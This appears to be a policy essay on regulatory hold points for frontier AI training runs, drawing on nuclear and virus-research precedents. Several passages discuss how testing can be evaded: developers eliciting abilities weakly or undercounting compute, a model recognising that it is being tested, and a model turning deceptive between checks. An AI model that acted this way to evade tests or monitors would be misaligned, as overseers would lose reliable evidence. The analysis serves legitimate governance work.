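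Fixed schedules instead give developers a reason to undercount compute. If the model would have scored highly at a hold, avoiding that hold with a false count saves the developer H + R, the same amount a false score saves under a trigger. But running chips uses electricity and leaves records that outsiders may be able to check, while there is no comparable evidence of how hard a team tried to elicit an ability.

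Capability triggers create a better incentive than fixed intervals in one respect. A developer that actually keeps a dangerous ability out of its model, for instance by removing certain biology texts from the training data, may never have to stop. Under a fixed schedule, it would still have to stop at every routine hold. This advantage depends on tests that can distinguish a model that lacks the ability from one whose ability testers failed to elicit.

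### Secret tests and outside testers

Keeping the test questions secret prevents a developer from training a model to fail them. De Mooy points to export controls as a precedent. The US government published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, so that companies knew which products the rules covered, but it kept its assessment methods classified. A licence could similarly list the kinds of ability that trigger a hold while the questions stay secret.

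Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to challenge. De Mooy argues that a developer cannot meaningfully contest a decision it does not understand, and calls for written reasons, an appeal and public statistics on outcomes. Keeping the questions secret does not prevent weak elicitation, and a model may still recognise that it is being tested even when the test is unfamiliar. The questions are also as hard to keep secret as the test text used for a loss limit.

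Outside testers can correct for weak elicitation if they have enough access. Kodama and Chen explain that evaluators under the EU code may receive a model's internal activity, its written reasoning and a version with minimal safeguards, where security allows. Testers should also be able to fine-tune a copy. If a little training on a task raises the score sharply, the model probably already had the ability and the original test missed it. The result is ambiguous if the training examples could have taught the ability from scratch.

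The EU code recommends at least 20 business days (about 28 calendar days) of access for such testing before release. Three holds of that length would add 84 days to the 90-day run. Testers are also scarce. A METR staff member said in 2024 that the organisation could not promise thorough evaluations at short notice for all the leading companies, but thought the companies' reluctance to share access was the larger obstacle.

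### Random extra checks

Random checks would make it risky to behave well only on the days when inspectors are expected. If an inspector checks a run on any given day with probability p, the chance of at least one check in a period of d days is

1 − (1 − p)^d.

With a 5% chance of a surprise check each day, the 90-day run would have four or five checks on average, and a 20-day gap between holds would include at least one 64% of the time. With a 2% daily chance, the run would average fewer than two checks, and the gap would include at least one only 33% of the time.

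The inspector could test copies of randomly chosen saved checkpoints without stopping the run each time. Random selection would also prevent the developer from offering only its weakest checkpoints. The developer would have to register a digital fingerprint of every checkpoint when saving it, so that it could not substitute another later. To check compute, the inspector could pick a day and compare the declared count with the records for the chips.

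These checks catch weak testing only if the inspector's own tests are better, and every extra test raises the risk of a false alarm. They also miss computing the developer hides at another site. The EU has the beginnings of such a system. In its guidelines, the Commission warns companies that do not sign the code to expect more requests for information and model access throughout a model's life.

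### Penalties for late discovery

A penalty deters cheating only if the expected fine is larger than the expected gain. If G is the gain from avoiding a hold and q is the chance of discovery, the fine must exceed G / q. For example, if avoiding a 10-day hold saves a developer $20 million and the chance of discovery is one in five, the fine must be more than $100 million.

California's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. From January 2027, New York's will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which lawmakers reduced from $10 million and $30 million. Neither state's penalties would deter the developer in this example unless regulators could charge it with dozens of violations. The EU's maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion, which could be enough.

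The chance of being caught matters just as much. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that enforcement of the California law will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions. California protects employees who report violations, but New York removed similar protections from its law in March 2026, along with a requirement for annual independent audits.

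Under the EU guidelines, a developer that fails to notify the Commission may face a fine, and its duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold. For a missed hold, a regulator could go further and require the developer to return to the checkpoint where it should have stopped, pass the review and repeat the later training. In the 90-day example, a developer that skipped the day-45 hold and was caught on day 80 would lose 35 days of work. The remedy would be weaker after release, especially if the weights had been published, because the developer could not recall every copy.

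## Two precedents outside AI: reactor power steps and a virus research grant

Nuclear regulators use both fixed hold points and measured limits, and they enforce them on companies that lose money whenever a reactor is idle. In 2016 an American research funder relied on a trigger alone when it let a virus project continue on condition that the researchers stop and report if an experiment gave a worrying result. The reactor holds worked much better, partly because of features that an AI regulator could copy.

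### Three consents at Flamanville 3

In May 2024, France's nuclear safety authority, then called ASN and now ASNR, authorised the French utility EDF to commission its Flamanville 3 nuclear reactor in Normandy. ASN's *Décision no 2024-DC-0780* (2024) required EDF to get further consent before first criticality, when the nuclear chain reaction first sustains itself, and again before exceeding 25% and then 80% of the planned full power.

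| Step | Date of consent | Days since the previous consent |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | 7 May 2024 | – |
| First criticality | 2 September 2024 | 118 |
| Above 25% of full power | 31 January 2025 | 151 |
| Above 80% of full power | 12 December 2025 | 315 |

The reviews were quick. EDF sent its evidence for first criticality on a Friday, and ASN (2024) consented the following Monday. According to ASNR's *Flamanville EPR* (2025), EDF applied on 21 January to exceed 25% power, added information on 29 January and received consent two days later. ASNR's *Décision nº CODEP-DCN-2025-076625* (2025) gave the last consent on a Friday, and World Nuclear News' *Flamanville EPR reaches full power* reports that the reactor reached 100% that Sunday.

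EDF had reached 80% in mid-November, according to the news summary site Particle.news, so it stayed at or below that level for about four more weeks while it finished tests and waited for consent. Even if EDF spent all four weeks waiting, the regulator's reviews took only about six weeks of the 15 months between EDF's first request and full power. Tests and technical checks took much of the rest. NEI Magazine's *Flamanville EPR hits full power* reports that EDF took the reactor offline for checks in February 2025, and that the project was some 12 years late.

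Each consent depended on evidence from the stage before. To exceed 25% power, EDF had to submit the results of its reactor core tests and show that the core's monitoring and protection system was working with cautious settings. To exceed 80%, it had to submit a file after its tests at 60% and update it after those at 80%. The file had to list every unresolved defect in equipment that mattered for safety, explain why each was acceptable for now and give a date for fixing it.

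ASN's decision also covers details that a rule for training runs would need:

- EDF had to write down the pass criteria for each test, tell the testers about them beforehand and allow for measurement error when it checked the results.
- Small rises above 25% or 80% did not break the rule if they were a normal part of the tests at that level.
- The consent for first criticality could lapse. If a new problem appeared and ASN judged the repairs significant, EDF had to apply again.

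The slow ascent also gave ASN time to watch the operator. In its annual report for 2024, ASN said that EDF had commissioned the reactor under good safety conditions, but that the first months of operation had shown that EDF needed tighter control of its operational work.

### Power steps and vibration limits at Vermont Yankee

The power increase at Vermont Yankee, a US reactor, also had fixed holds, but vibration readings could stop it between them. On 2 March 2006 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) allowed the owner, Entergy, to raise the reactor's maximum heat output by 20%, from 1,593 to 1,912 megawatts. The stronger steam flow could shake the steam dryer, a large metal structure that removes water droplets from the steam. The original dryers at the Quad Cities plant in Illinois were severely damaged after a similar increase.

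Entergy drafted a licence condition and a test plan after discussions with NRC staff. Ennis (2006), in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Station*, sets out the final condition, and Manoly (2006), in *Staff Technical Basis for Continued Power Ascension of Vermont Yankee*, describes Entergy's more detailed procedure. Between them, they required Entergy to:

- raise power by no more than 16 megawatts an hour, and read 32 strain gauges on the steam pipes every hour;
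- pause for 4 hours after each rise of 40 megawatts, or 2.5% of the original maximum;
- hold for at least 24 hours at 105%, 110% and 115%, inspect the plant, send the NRC an evaluation, and stay there until 96 hours after the NRC confirmed receiving it;
- stop the ascent if vibration reached a lower limit, called Level 2, and reduce power if it reached a higher one, called Level 1.

The Level 1 limit corresponded to a stress of 13,600 pounds per square inch (psi) in the dryer, the fatigue limit in the American engineering code for pressure vessels. Level 2 corresponded to 80% of that, or 10,880 psi. Entergy could not measure this stress directly because the dryer had no instruments. It measured pressure fluctuations in the steam pipes, then used one computer model to calculate the loads on the dryer and another to calculate the stress. The pipe readings were a proxy for the danger, much as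 a loss value or a test score is in AI.

Entergy began the ascent on 4 March and reached the Level 2 limit the next day. In a second memorandum with the same title, Manoly (2006) describes a further halt in April.

| | First halt | Second halt |
|---|---|---|
| Power, as a share of the original maximum | 105% | 112.5% |
| Entergy reports reaching Level 2 | 5 March | 6 April |
| Entergy submits its analysis | 26 March | 20 April |
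| NRC staff clear the next stage | 31 March, up to 110% | 21 April, up to 115% |
| Calculated stress in the most heavily loaded part | 2,920 psi | 3,287 psi |

The two halts took up 41 of the first 48 days. Entergy spent 35 of those days preparing its analyses, and the NRC staff spent six reviewing them.

The second halt better supports adding measured limits to fixed steps. At 110%, the readings had been within the limits and the staff had let Entergy continue. Halfway to the next long hold, a pressure fluctuation at 143 cycles a second reached the limit in one steam pipe. With only the three long holds, Entergy would have continued to 115%.

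The calculated stress, which adds the results of two models, was only 21% of the fatigue limit at the first halt and 24% at the second. After each halt, Entergy revised the pipe-reading limits that had triggered it. Google can also update its alert threshold after an alert, but Entergy had less freedom. The fatigue limit stayed at 13,600 psi, and only the calculation that linked it to the pipe readings changed. NRC staff reviewed that calculation with consultants from Argonne National Laboratory and compared the new limits with readings from Quad Cities. The licence also barred Entergy from relaxing the Level 1 criteria without the NRC's approval.

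Not all the revisions favoured the company. In April, Entergy raised the uncertainty it assumed in one model from 15% to 25%. This lowered the limits overall, although the new version allowed higher peaks at the frequencies where the pipes had resonated.

Vermont Yankee's cap on how fast power could rise made the vibration limit more reliable, because power could increase by at most 16 megawatts, about 1% of the original maximum, between hourly readings. An AI developer that sets an alert score has no such cap and has to guess how fast its model will improve between tests. A regulator could cap a developer's daily compute, but the model might still improve faster than expected if the training method was unusually efficient.

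The licence also required Entergy to return to 1,593 megawatts if it had not resolved the remaining uncertainties about the dryer within 90 days of the amendment.

### The combined design in a training run

NRC staff let Entergy raise reactor power only to the next hold point, and only while the readings stayed within the limits for that step. A regulator could let a training run proceed on the same terms.

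Suppose the 90-day run from the earlier example stops for its day-23 hold, and the developer forecasts that loss will fall to 0.82 by the next hold on day 45. The regulator could release the run until day 45 or until loss reaches 0.80, whichever comes first. If training goes as forecast, the run stops on day 45. If loss reaches 0.80 on day 30, it stops 15 days earlier. The regulator would then use the latest results to set the next limit, so it would not have to choose every loss milestone before the run began.

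A stricter limit could work like Level 1 and require the developer to return to the last approved checkpoint. In the RL stage, the limit would have to apply to a test score instead of a loss value.

The drawback is that nobody can schedule the extra halts in advance. Two halts as long as those at Vermont Yankee would lengthen the 90-day run by 41 days, or almost half. Entergy spent much of the Vermont Yankee halts on analysis that it began only after the alarm, so a developer could shorten its own halts by preparing follow-up tests beforehand.

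### The stop clause in the EcoHealth grant

In 2014, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) gave EcoHealth Alliance, a non-profit in New York, a grant to study the risk of bat coronaviruses spreading to people. EcoHealth passed part of the work to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. One clause in the grant resembled a capability trigger. How well that clause worked is a separate question from where Covid-19 came from.

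The fullest account of the clause is *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor* (2023), an audit by the inspector general of HHS, the US health department and NIH's parent department. In May 2016, NIH staff asked whether the planned experiments fell under a pause in federal funding for work that could make certain viruses more dangerous. EcoHealth replied that the work was highly unlikely to have that effect. It also offered to stop all experiments with a modified virus immediately if the virus grew better than set benchmarks, inform NIH and help decide what to do next. NIH accepted this in July and let the work go ahead.

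The benchmark was one log, which means a tenfold increase over the parent strain:

log₁₀(growth of modified virus / growth of parent strain) > 1.

NIH revised the terms in 2018. According to the auditors, the new terms required EcoHealth to notify NIH immediately of such growth, and further research might need a government review, but EcoHealth no longer faced a hold point requiring it to stop.

### What the experiments showed

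According to a staff report by the House Oversight Democrats, the Wuhan researchers put the spike proteins of other bat coronaviruses on a natural one called WIV1. A coronavirus enters cells by attaching its spike to a receptor, and the researchers then infected mice that carried the human version of that receptor. Mice that received one of the modified viruses became sicker than mice that received WIV1, according to a letter from NIH (2021) to a member of Congress. PolitiFact reports that the modified virus had a viral load 1,000 to 10,000 times as high (three to four logs).

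NIH and EcoHealth disagree about when NIH learned of this:

- On 25 April 2018, EcoHealth emailed NIH its report on the fourth year of the grant, which it says contained the results.
- At the end of September 2019, its report on the fifth year was due.
- On 23 July 2021, NIH asked for the missing report, and EcoHealth submitted it on 3 August.
- On 20 October 2021, NIH wrote in its letter to Congress that EcoHealth had "failed to report this finding right away". It gave EcoHealth five days to submit all its unpublished data.

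### EcoHealth's defence

EcoHealth argues that it reported the results promptly in April 2018, that it discussed the report with NIH by telephone that July, and that nobody at NIH objected. It also says NIH never set a time limit for notification. The auditors agreed with NIH that including a result in an annual report was not immediate notification. But they found no evidence that NIH had clearly explained how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should notify it. NIH could not establish whether the two reports described the same experiment.

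NIH had not yet revised the terms in April 2018, so if the result did exceed the benchmark, EcoHealth had to stop work on the virus as well as report the result.

EcoHealth denies that the result exceeded the benchmark. It says the researchers counted copies of the viral genome, which include dead and incomplete viruses, whereas virologists normally measure growth by viral titer, the number of viruses that can still infect cells. It also says that the difference appeared only early in the experiment, and that the researchers used few mice and never repeated the work. The auditors did not assess the science. However, EcoHealth wrote in its fifth-year report, quoted in NIH (2022), that the modified virus "showed an increasing viral titer after infection". EcoHealth later said that nobody had measured titers.

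The clause left room for this dispute because, as the auditors and NIH describe it, it set a number without specifying how or when to measure growth. Suppose that on the second day the parent strain produces 10⁴ genome copies per gram of tissue and the modified virus 10⁷, and that by the last day both produce 10⁷. The difference is three logs on the second day and zero on the last, so results from the same mice could breach the benchmark or comply with it, depending on the day chosen. Members of Congress similarly complained in their *Letter to Dr. Lawrence Tabak* (2022) that EcoHealth's proposal did not specify how it would judge whether a virus caused more disease.

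The two sides also dispute why the fifth-year report was late. EcoHealth says it uploaded the report in July 2019, but NIH's online system locked it out when the grant was renewed. The auditors found a draft that EcoHealth had started that month, but no evidence that it had uploaded the full report or told NIH about a lockout. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, said in testimony quoted by the Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Pandemic (2024) that he believed staff had telephoned repeatedly, and that he had a list of emails NIH never answered. NIH was also at fault, because its rules required it to follow up on a late report within 30 days and it took almost two years.

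### Missing records and late penalties

In November 2021, NIH asked for the original laboratory notebooks and data files. EcoHealth replied that it had no copies, because the Wuhan institute had created and kept the records. NIH had a legal right to see them but no practical way to get them. EcoHealth pointed out that NIH had ordered it to stop funding the institute 18 months earlier, and that political tension had since cut off communication. The auditors accepted that this had made it harder to get the records, but held that EcoHealth still had a duty to secure access.

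NIH (2022) ended the Wuhan institute's part of the grant that August. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2024) suspended EcoHealth from federal funding programmes on 15 May 2024. The department's reasons included a failure to tell NIH that viruses "appeared to grow beyond permissible thresholds" (quoted in KTVZ's *US government suspends funding for virus research group*). HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) made the exclusion formal in January 2025, more than three years after NIH's letter to Congress. Bloomberg Law's *Group Involved in Wuhan Virus Studies Debarred by US Health Dept* (2025) reports that the exclusion lasts five years and also covers Daszak.

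### What happened when nobody reported anything

| | Flamanville 3 | Vermont Yankee | EcoHealth grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| What could start a hold | Set power levels | Set power levels or a vibration limit | More than tenfold growth |
| Who saw the results first | EDF | Entergy | The Wuhan laboratory |
| Routine reports to the authority | At least weekly until full power | After each 5% step | Yearly |
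| If no evidence arrived | Power stayed where it was | Power stayed where it was | Research continued |

The reactor operators, like the Wuhan researchers, saw their own results first. But heat output is hard to hide because it also shows up in the steam flow and in the electricity a plant produces. The NRC staff received the vibration data and evaluated them independently. NIH had only what EcoHealth chose to report, and EcoHealth depended on a laboratory in another country.

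The default mattered even more. EDF could not exceed 25% until the regulator consented. At its scheduled holds, Entergy could proceed once 96 hours had passed since the NRC confirmed receiving an evaluation, unless the staff raised a safety concern. If Entergy sent nothing, the 96 hours never began. Under the EcoHealth grant, work continued unless the researchers reported a problem, so NIH heard nothing whether a result was harmless, dangerous but unreported, or never checked.

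The grant had a fixed check, the yearly report. But according to EcoHealth, NIH renewed the grant for five years in July 2019, two months before the fifth-year report was due. The research could therefore continue without the report, which made the report a deadline rather than a hold point.

Current capability triggers in AI resemble the grant in that the developer sees the score first and decides whether it is worrying. A regulator could change this without better tests by requiring the developer to submit every score, worrying or not, and to stop the run if one is missing. The developer could still submit a false score.

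### Where the reactor comparison fails

An operator can lower a reactor's power within hours, which also reduces the stress on the steam dryer. But a trained model keeps its abilities when training stops. The developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, but the later weights remain dangerous until the developer deletes every copy. Even then, the developer still knows how to train such a model again. A slightly late hold may do little harm at a reactor, but in a training run it may leave weights that thieves can steal. AI holds therefore need a larger safety margin than the 20% between Level 2 and Level 1.

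Engineers at Vermont Yankee also knew what to look for. They had a fatigue limit of 13,600 psi from an engineering code, a list of vulnerable parts and an example of a dryer that had failed. Reactors can still behave unexpectedly. At Flamanville, some heat exchangers performed worse than expected, and earlier reactors of the same type had shown fluctuations in the flow of water into the core. But engineers could measure these problems and add them to their calculations. AI developers have no equivalent limit, because nobody knows which loss value or test score corresponds to a severe danger.

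A reactor also has a planned full power, so 25% and 80% mean the same thing to the operator and the regulator. A quarter of a training run's compute is easy to define, but does not correspond to a quarter of the model's final ability. Unlike a steam dryer, a model may also recognise that someone is testing it.

### Where the virus comparison fails

Retesting a training run is much easier than repeating the Wuhan experiment. Without the notebooks, NIH could not check how the researchers obtained their results. An AI developer that keeps its checkpoints can give an inspector the same model years later, and the inspector can run the original test or a better one. This is a strong reason to make developers save checkpoints and register their fingerprints.

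The researchers also had to create the modified virus before they could measure how well it grew, so by the time the clause could take effect, a more dangerous virus might already exist. AI training is more gradual, so testers can sometimes find an ability while it is still weak.

The same penalty would be less effective against a frontier AI company. EcoHealth depended mainly on government grants and contracts, so a ban on federal funding threatened its existence. A frontier AI company gets most of its money from customers and investors, and could survive such a ban. A regulator would need the power to stop the training run itself, and NIH never had that kind of power over research at the laboratory in Wuhan.

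## Hold points in designs for an international licence

The nuclear regulators in France and the United States each supervised plants on their own territory, and the operators had to obey them. An international licence for training runs would have to work between governments that compete with each other. Several researchers have drafted such a licence, or national rules that other countries could copy. Most of these drafts set hold points by compute or model size and use capability tests to decide whether a run may continue.

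### What the parties would have to agree on

A government that makes its laboratories stop will want its rivals to stop at the same point, so every party has to interpret the definition of that point in the same way. Even a count of operations can be disputed, because chips can calculate with more or less precise numbers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research group. The treaty counts either the equivalent number of 16-bit operations or the total in the developer's chosen format, whichever is higher. A proposal posted on an online forum instead weights operations by format, counting an 8-bit operation as 1 and a 16-bit operation as 1.2. A run of 9 × 10²⁴ 16-bit operations would stay below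 a threshold of 10²⁵ under the treaty but exceed it under the forum proposal.

Inspectors also need to check the count while protecting a company's secrets. The MIRI draft would have them examine training code and data under supervision, with each access logged, and would bar them from removing storage devices or data from the site.

Compute limits are easier to apply equally than judgements about safety. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* points out that a compute limit applies to all frontier companies alike, whereas a government could use a subjective risk assessment to punish a company it disliked. The temptation would be greater between states, because an inspector could delay a foreign competitor by calling its model dangerous.

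The parties would also need a way to change the rule faster than states normally amend treaties. In the MIRI draft, the head of the technical body can change a compute threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the governing council, initially the United States and China, agrees to keep it.

### Where the designs put their holds

Avin's blueprint for national rules, in *AI Regulation*, would require a developer to get permission before training a high-risk model. The developer would first train a minimal version for outside evaluators to test, then train larger models in steps, sending checkpoints to the evaluators and registering them with the regulator. If an unexpected risk appeared, the developer would have to stop, report it and fund research into the cause.

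The test of the minimal version is a hold point, because the larger models cannot be trained until the result is in. The later tests are closer to witness points, since training can continue while the evaluators work. Avin does not specify the size of the steps, and acknowledges that the blueprint does not cover a model that becomes deceptive between two steps without earlier warning.

The forum proposal gives inspectors more power during the run. Above a first compute threshold, state or international inspectors would test the model at various points in training and could pause the run whenever they saw evidence of danger, though the developer could appeal. A fixed share of the run's compute would be reserved for testing, so a company could not deny inspectors the chips they needed. Above a second threshold, a run would need support from a supermajority of an expert board and from every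 participating state.

Both thresholds would rise slightly every day on a published schedule, and the board could lower them quickly after a discovery that made training more efficient. The compute count would include any model that had generated training data. This is the strictest of the four counting rules in the earlier example, the one that includes the teacher model.

In *Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, the hold comes between generations of models:

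- Companies register their plans in advance, including the conditions under which they would halt a run.
- On 1 January, the regulator raises the limit on the size of training runs.
- The regulator treats all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together, and tests them.
- On 31 December, it approves the models that pass for sale. If none pass, the next increase has to wait.

The 90-day run from the earlier examples could start on 1 January, finish at the end of March and wait nine months for approval. A company that finished in February would gain nothing by finishing early, which removes much of the incentive to rush. Companies could also get limited access to their competitors' models to look for unsafe behaviour, and they would have a commercial reason to search thoroughly.

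The plan does not directly regulate dangerous behaviour during training. A commenter on the proposal worried that a laboratory would be tempted to use an unapproved model internally. The regulator might also never approve the next generation, because models become more dangerous as they approach superintelligence.

Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* outlines a gradual route to approval under national law and also proposes an international AI agency to monitor and certify each country's rules. Countries without certified rules could not import advanced chips. Each country would still impose the hold itself, before training begins, and access to chips would give governments a reason to enforce it.

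Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, propose what they call a Compute Pause Button. They reject capability tests as the main trigger because such tests cannot detect dangers that nobody has thought of. They would use compute to trigger the pause and broad capability tests to adjust the threshold. When a new model matches an older one with less compute, an expert panel could lower the threshold. The simplest way to do that is

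new threshold = old threshold × (compute of new model / compute of older model).

With the estimates given earlier for Magic and DeepSeek, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would fall to 10²⁵ × (1.5 × 10²³ / (8 × 10²⁴)) ≈ 2 × 10²³ FLOP. This correction comes only after someone has trained the efficient model and let others test it, so a company could keep its method secret and use it for several more runs under the old threshold.

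### MIRI's low ceiling

The MIRI draft has the strictest limits. At a steady rate, the 90-day run uses 4 × 10²³ FLOP a day, so it would cross both main thresholds in its first three days.

| Training compute | Rule in the draft | When the 90-day run would get there |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring | First 36 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval before the start, and monitoring | Until midway through day 3 |
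| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited, with possible exceptions | The rest of the run |

In practice the run would never start, because the developer has to report its plan in advance. For a run in the middle band, American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both give written approval. The developer submits its code, data and compute estimate, and can use only training methods on an approved list. During the run, the technical body can ask for checkpoints. If it finds worrying abilities or behaviour, it can pause that run, or a whole class of runs, until it considers them safe.

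The draft therefore has a fixed hold before training and a capability trigger during it. As at Flamanville, work cannot begin without consent. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base the limits on capability alone, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it.

The draft sets the ceiling slightly below the roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP used to train DeepSeek-V3, to leave room for better methods. Magic's reported 50-fold gain in efficiency would use up that room. If the gain held at a larger scale, a legal run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model as strong as one trained with DeepSeek's later method on 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The draft's main defences are the list of approved methods and a ban on research into better ones, both of which are harder to enforce than a compute limit.

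Further training on a model that predates the treaty would have a stricter limit of 10²³ FLOP, because the developer starts with most of the work already done. The RL stage of the 90-day run uses about 100 times that much.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty. They offer the treaty as an end point that states could approach in stages.

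### What inspectors could verify

Large data centres are hard to hide because of their size and power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. If its chips work at 40% of their top speed, the 90-day run needs

4 × 10²³ / (86,400 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4) ≈ 12,000 H100s.

A slightly smaller hidden site could do the same work in just over 100 days, so satellites and power records would not be enough. The draft requires countries to put every cluster larger than 16 H100s in a declared site that inspectors can visit. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to reach the monitoring threshold of 10²² FLOP and two years to reach the ceiling.

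To show how chips are used as well as where they are, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that each company log every workload, recording who ran it, on which chips, for how long, and with what code and data. The log would also link each job run by an AI agent to the agent that started it. Staff and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs into categories such as serving customers, capabilities research and safety research. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects that it had classified as non-capabilities work. An outside auditor would check the result.

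An inspector could use the same records to add up the compute used for a declared training run. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* suggests that inspectors start with the jobs that use the most compute.

Dean and Larsen concede that determined cheating would defeat the basic scheme, but argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then. If this is 6% of a company's total compute, the error matters much more for some rules than for others. A company with a 15% limit on research could be using 21%, which weakens the limit but leaves most of its effect. But 6% of a fleet of 200,000 H100s is 12,000 chips, enough to hide the whole 90-day run.

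Loss and capability triggers require access to the model as well.

| Trigger | What inspectors need | What could leak | Main way to cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip counts and workload records | Research plans, code and data | Undeclared chips or mislabelled jobs |
| Loss | A shared secret text, the weights, and a correction for tokenizers | The weights or the text | Training that raises loss without weakening the model |
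| Capabilities | Expert testers, secret tests, the weights and permission to fine-tune them | The weights or dangerous knowledge | Weak elicitation |

A capability trigger still requires compute records, because a model trained on unmonitored chips would never reach the testers. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that nearly any restriction on AI research needs such records, since a company can break the rule on chips that nobody is monitoring.

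Testers working inside the company could use both kinds of evidence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares Anthropic's promised embedded evaluators with the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks, and wants them to examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished models. Between rival states, this means giving foreigners access to a company's most valuable work. Amodei treats global coordination as a separate step that may be much harder.

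### Limiting research compute instead of runs

Dean and Larsen want the records mainly to support a cap on capabilities research. In their invented example, a company cuts this research from 64% of its compute to 19%, while the share used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. In an overview under the same title, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to establish a more durable policy.

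They argue that, to slow development, a rule has to reduce the inputs to progress or make companies use them less efficiently. A company waiting at a hold can still use its chips to test better methods, generate training data and run AI agents that do research. A cap would cover all this work as well as the training run. A company could not avoid the cap by splitting the run into smaller parts, because every part would count towards the same total.

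The difficulty is deciding what counts as capabilities research. Dean and Larsen include any work that improves capabilities, even if it also improves safety, but admit that a precise definition is hard. AI Futures Project, which published their overview on its blog, had suggested a partial solution in August. A company would spend at least 70% of its compute on customers and 25% on safety research whose code and results it published. If it used the 25% for capabilities research, it would pay the full cost and give its competitors the benefits.

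A cap would also make holds safer if the company slowed its training runs in proportion. Cutting research from 64% of compute to 15% would lengthen the 90-day run to 90 × 64/15 = 384 days. In the earlier example of an early-warning test, the model gained half a point a day and the alert score could be no higher than 57. At the slower rate, it would gain about 0.12 points a day and the alert score could be as high as 68. But a company could protect its most important run by cutting experiments instead, and the model would then improve as fast as before.

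AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant cap gains most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, although the time would be more valuable later. One alternative is a deployment lag, under which a company may use a model for AI research only after a set period has passed since the model finished training. AI Futures Project suggests at least nine months. Training could continue, but a powerful new model could not immediately help build the next one. The lag has more effect when progress is fast, because a nine-month-old model is then further behind the newest one.

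elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, judge caps to be about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally combine them. The cap slows research immediately, while the lag has greater long-term benefits. The think tank IFP would make a similar shift of resources conditional. If automated AI research crossed a risk threshold, policy would encourage companies to move compute to other uses. This is a capability trigger that redirects compute instead of stopping a run.

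Cutting capabilities research may do little to reduce risk, according to one economic model. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking extra compute for safety research from customers with taking it from capabilities research. In the main scenario, taking compute from customers, and taking more of it early on, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. But the model limits how long any capability may be delayed, so it cannot test the long slowdown that MIRI wants. Its results also depend on assumptions about how much safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured.

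### How often nuclear inspectors visit

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) bases its inspection intervals on conversion time, the time a country would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a weapon. Its inspectors aim to detect the loss of enough material for one weapon, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, within a set period.

| Material | Approximate conversion time | Detection goal |
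|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Days to weeks | One month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | One to three months | Three months |
| Natural or low-enriched uranium | Three months to a year | One year |

The goals are a compromise. Plutonium metal takes only about 7 to 10 days to convert, so an inspector who visits monthly could arrive too late. The agency can also lengthen the intervals in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear material or activities.

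For a training run, the equivalent of conversion time is the time a developer would need to get from its present checkpoint to a dangerous model. Suppose inspectors think the 90-day run will become dangerous on day 68, eight days into the RL stage. They should allow for faster progress than planned, so

longest interval = expected days to danger / e,

where e is how many times faster than expected progress might be. With e = 2, the first hold comes after 68 / 2 = 34 days. If the model is on schedule, 34 days remain and the next hold comes 17 days later. Counting only days of training, the holds fall on about days 34, 51, 60 and 64, and the developer pauses the run during each inspection.

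These holds become more frequent as the model nears dangerous capabilities. Under Anthropic's old fourfold rule, the second check would have come on day 90, 22 days too late. If holds came at each quarter of the run, the last would fall on the day the model becomes dangerous.

By the same calculation, a base model saved on day 60 would need only eight more days of training to become dangerous, or four if the developer finds a method twice as efficient. Such a checkpoint, like stored plutonium, therefore needs frequent inspection even when nobody is using it.

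The weak point is the estimate of day 68, which inspectors would have to base on capability tests and revise at every hold. If the model became dangerous on day 50 instead, the hold on day 51 would come too late, even though progress had never sped up.

Unlike nuclear conversion times, which change little, a developer's training time can be shortened by improving its methods or adding chips. With ten times as many chips, it could do 68 days of work in about a week if training could use them all efficiently. Inspectors would therefore have to base the interval between visits on all the chips a company could use. Even under the same formula, a large laboratory would get more visits than a small one, and its government might consider that unfair.

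### The politics of 2026

The United States has so far chosen voluntary controls. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

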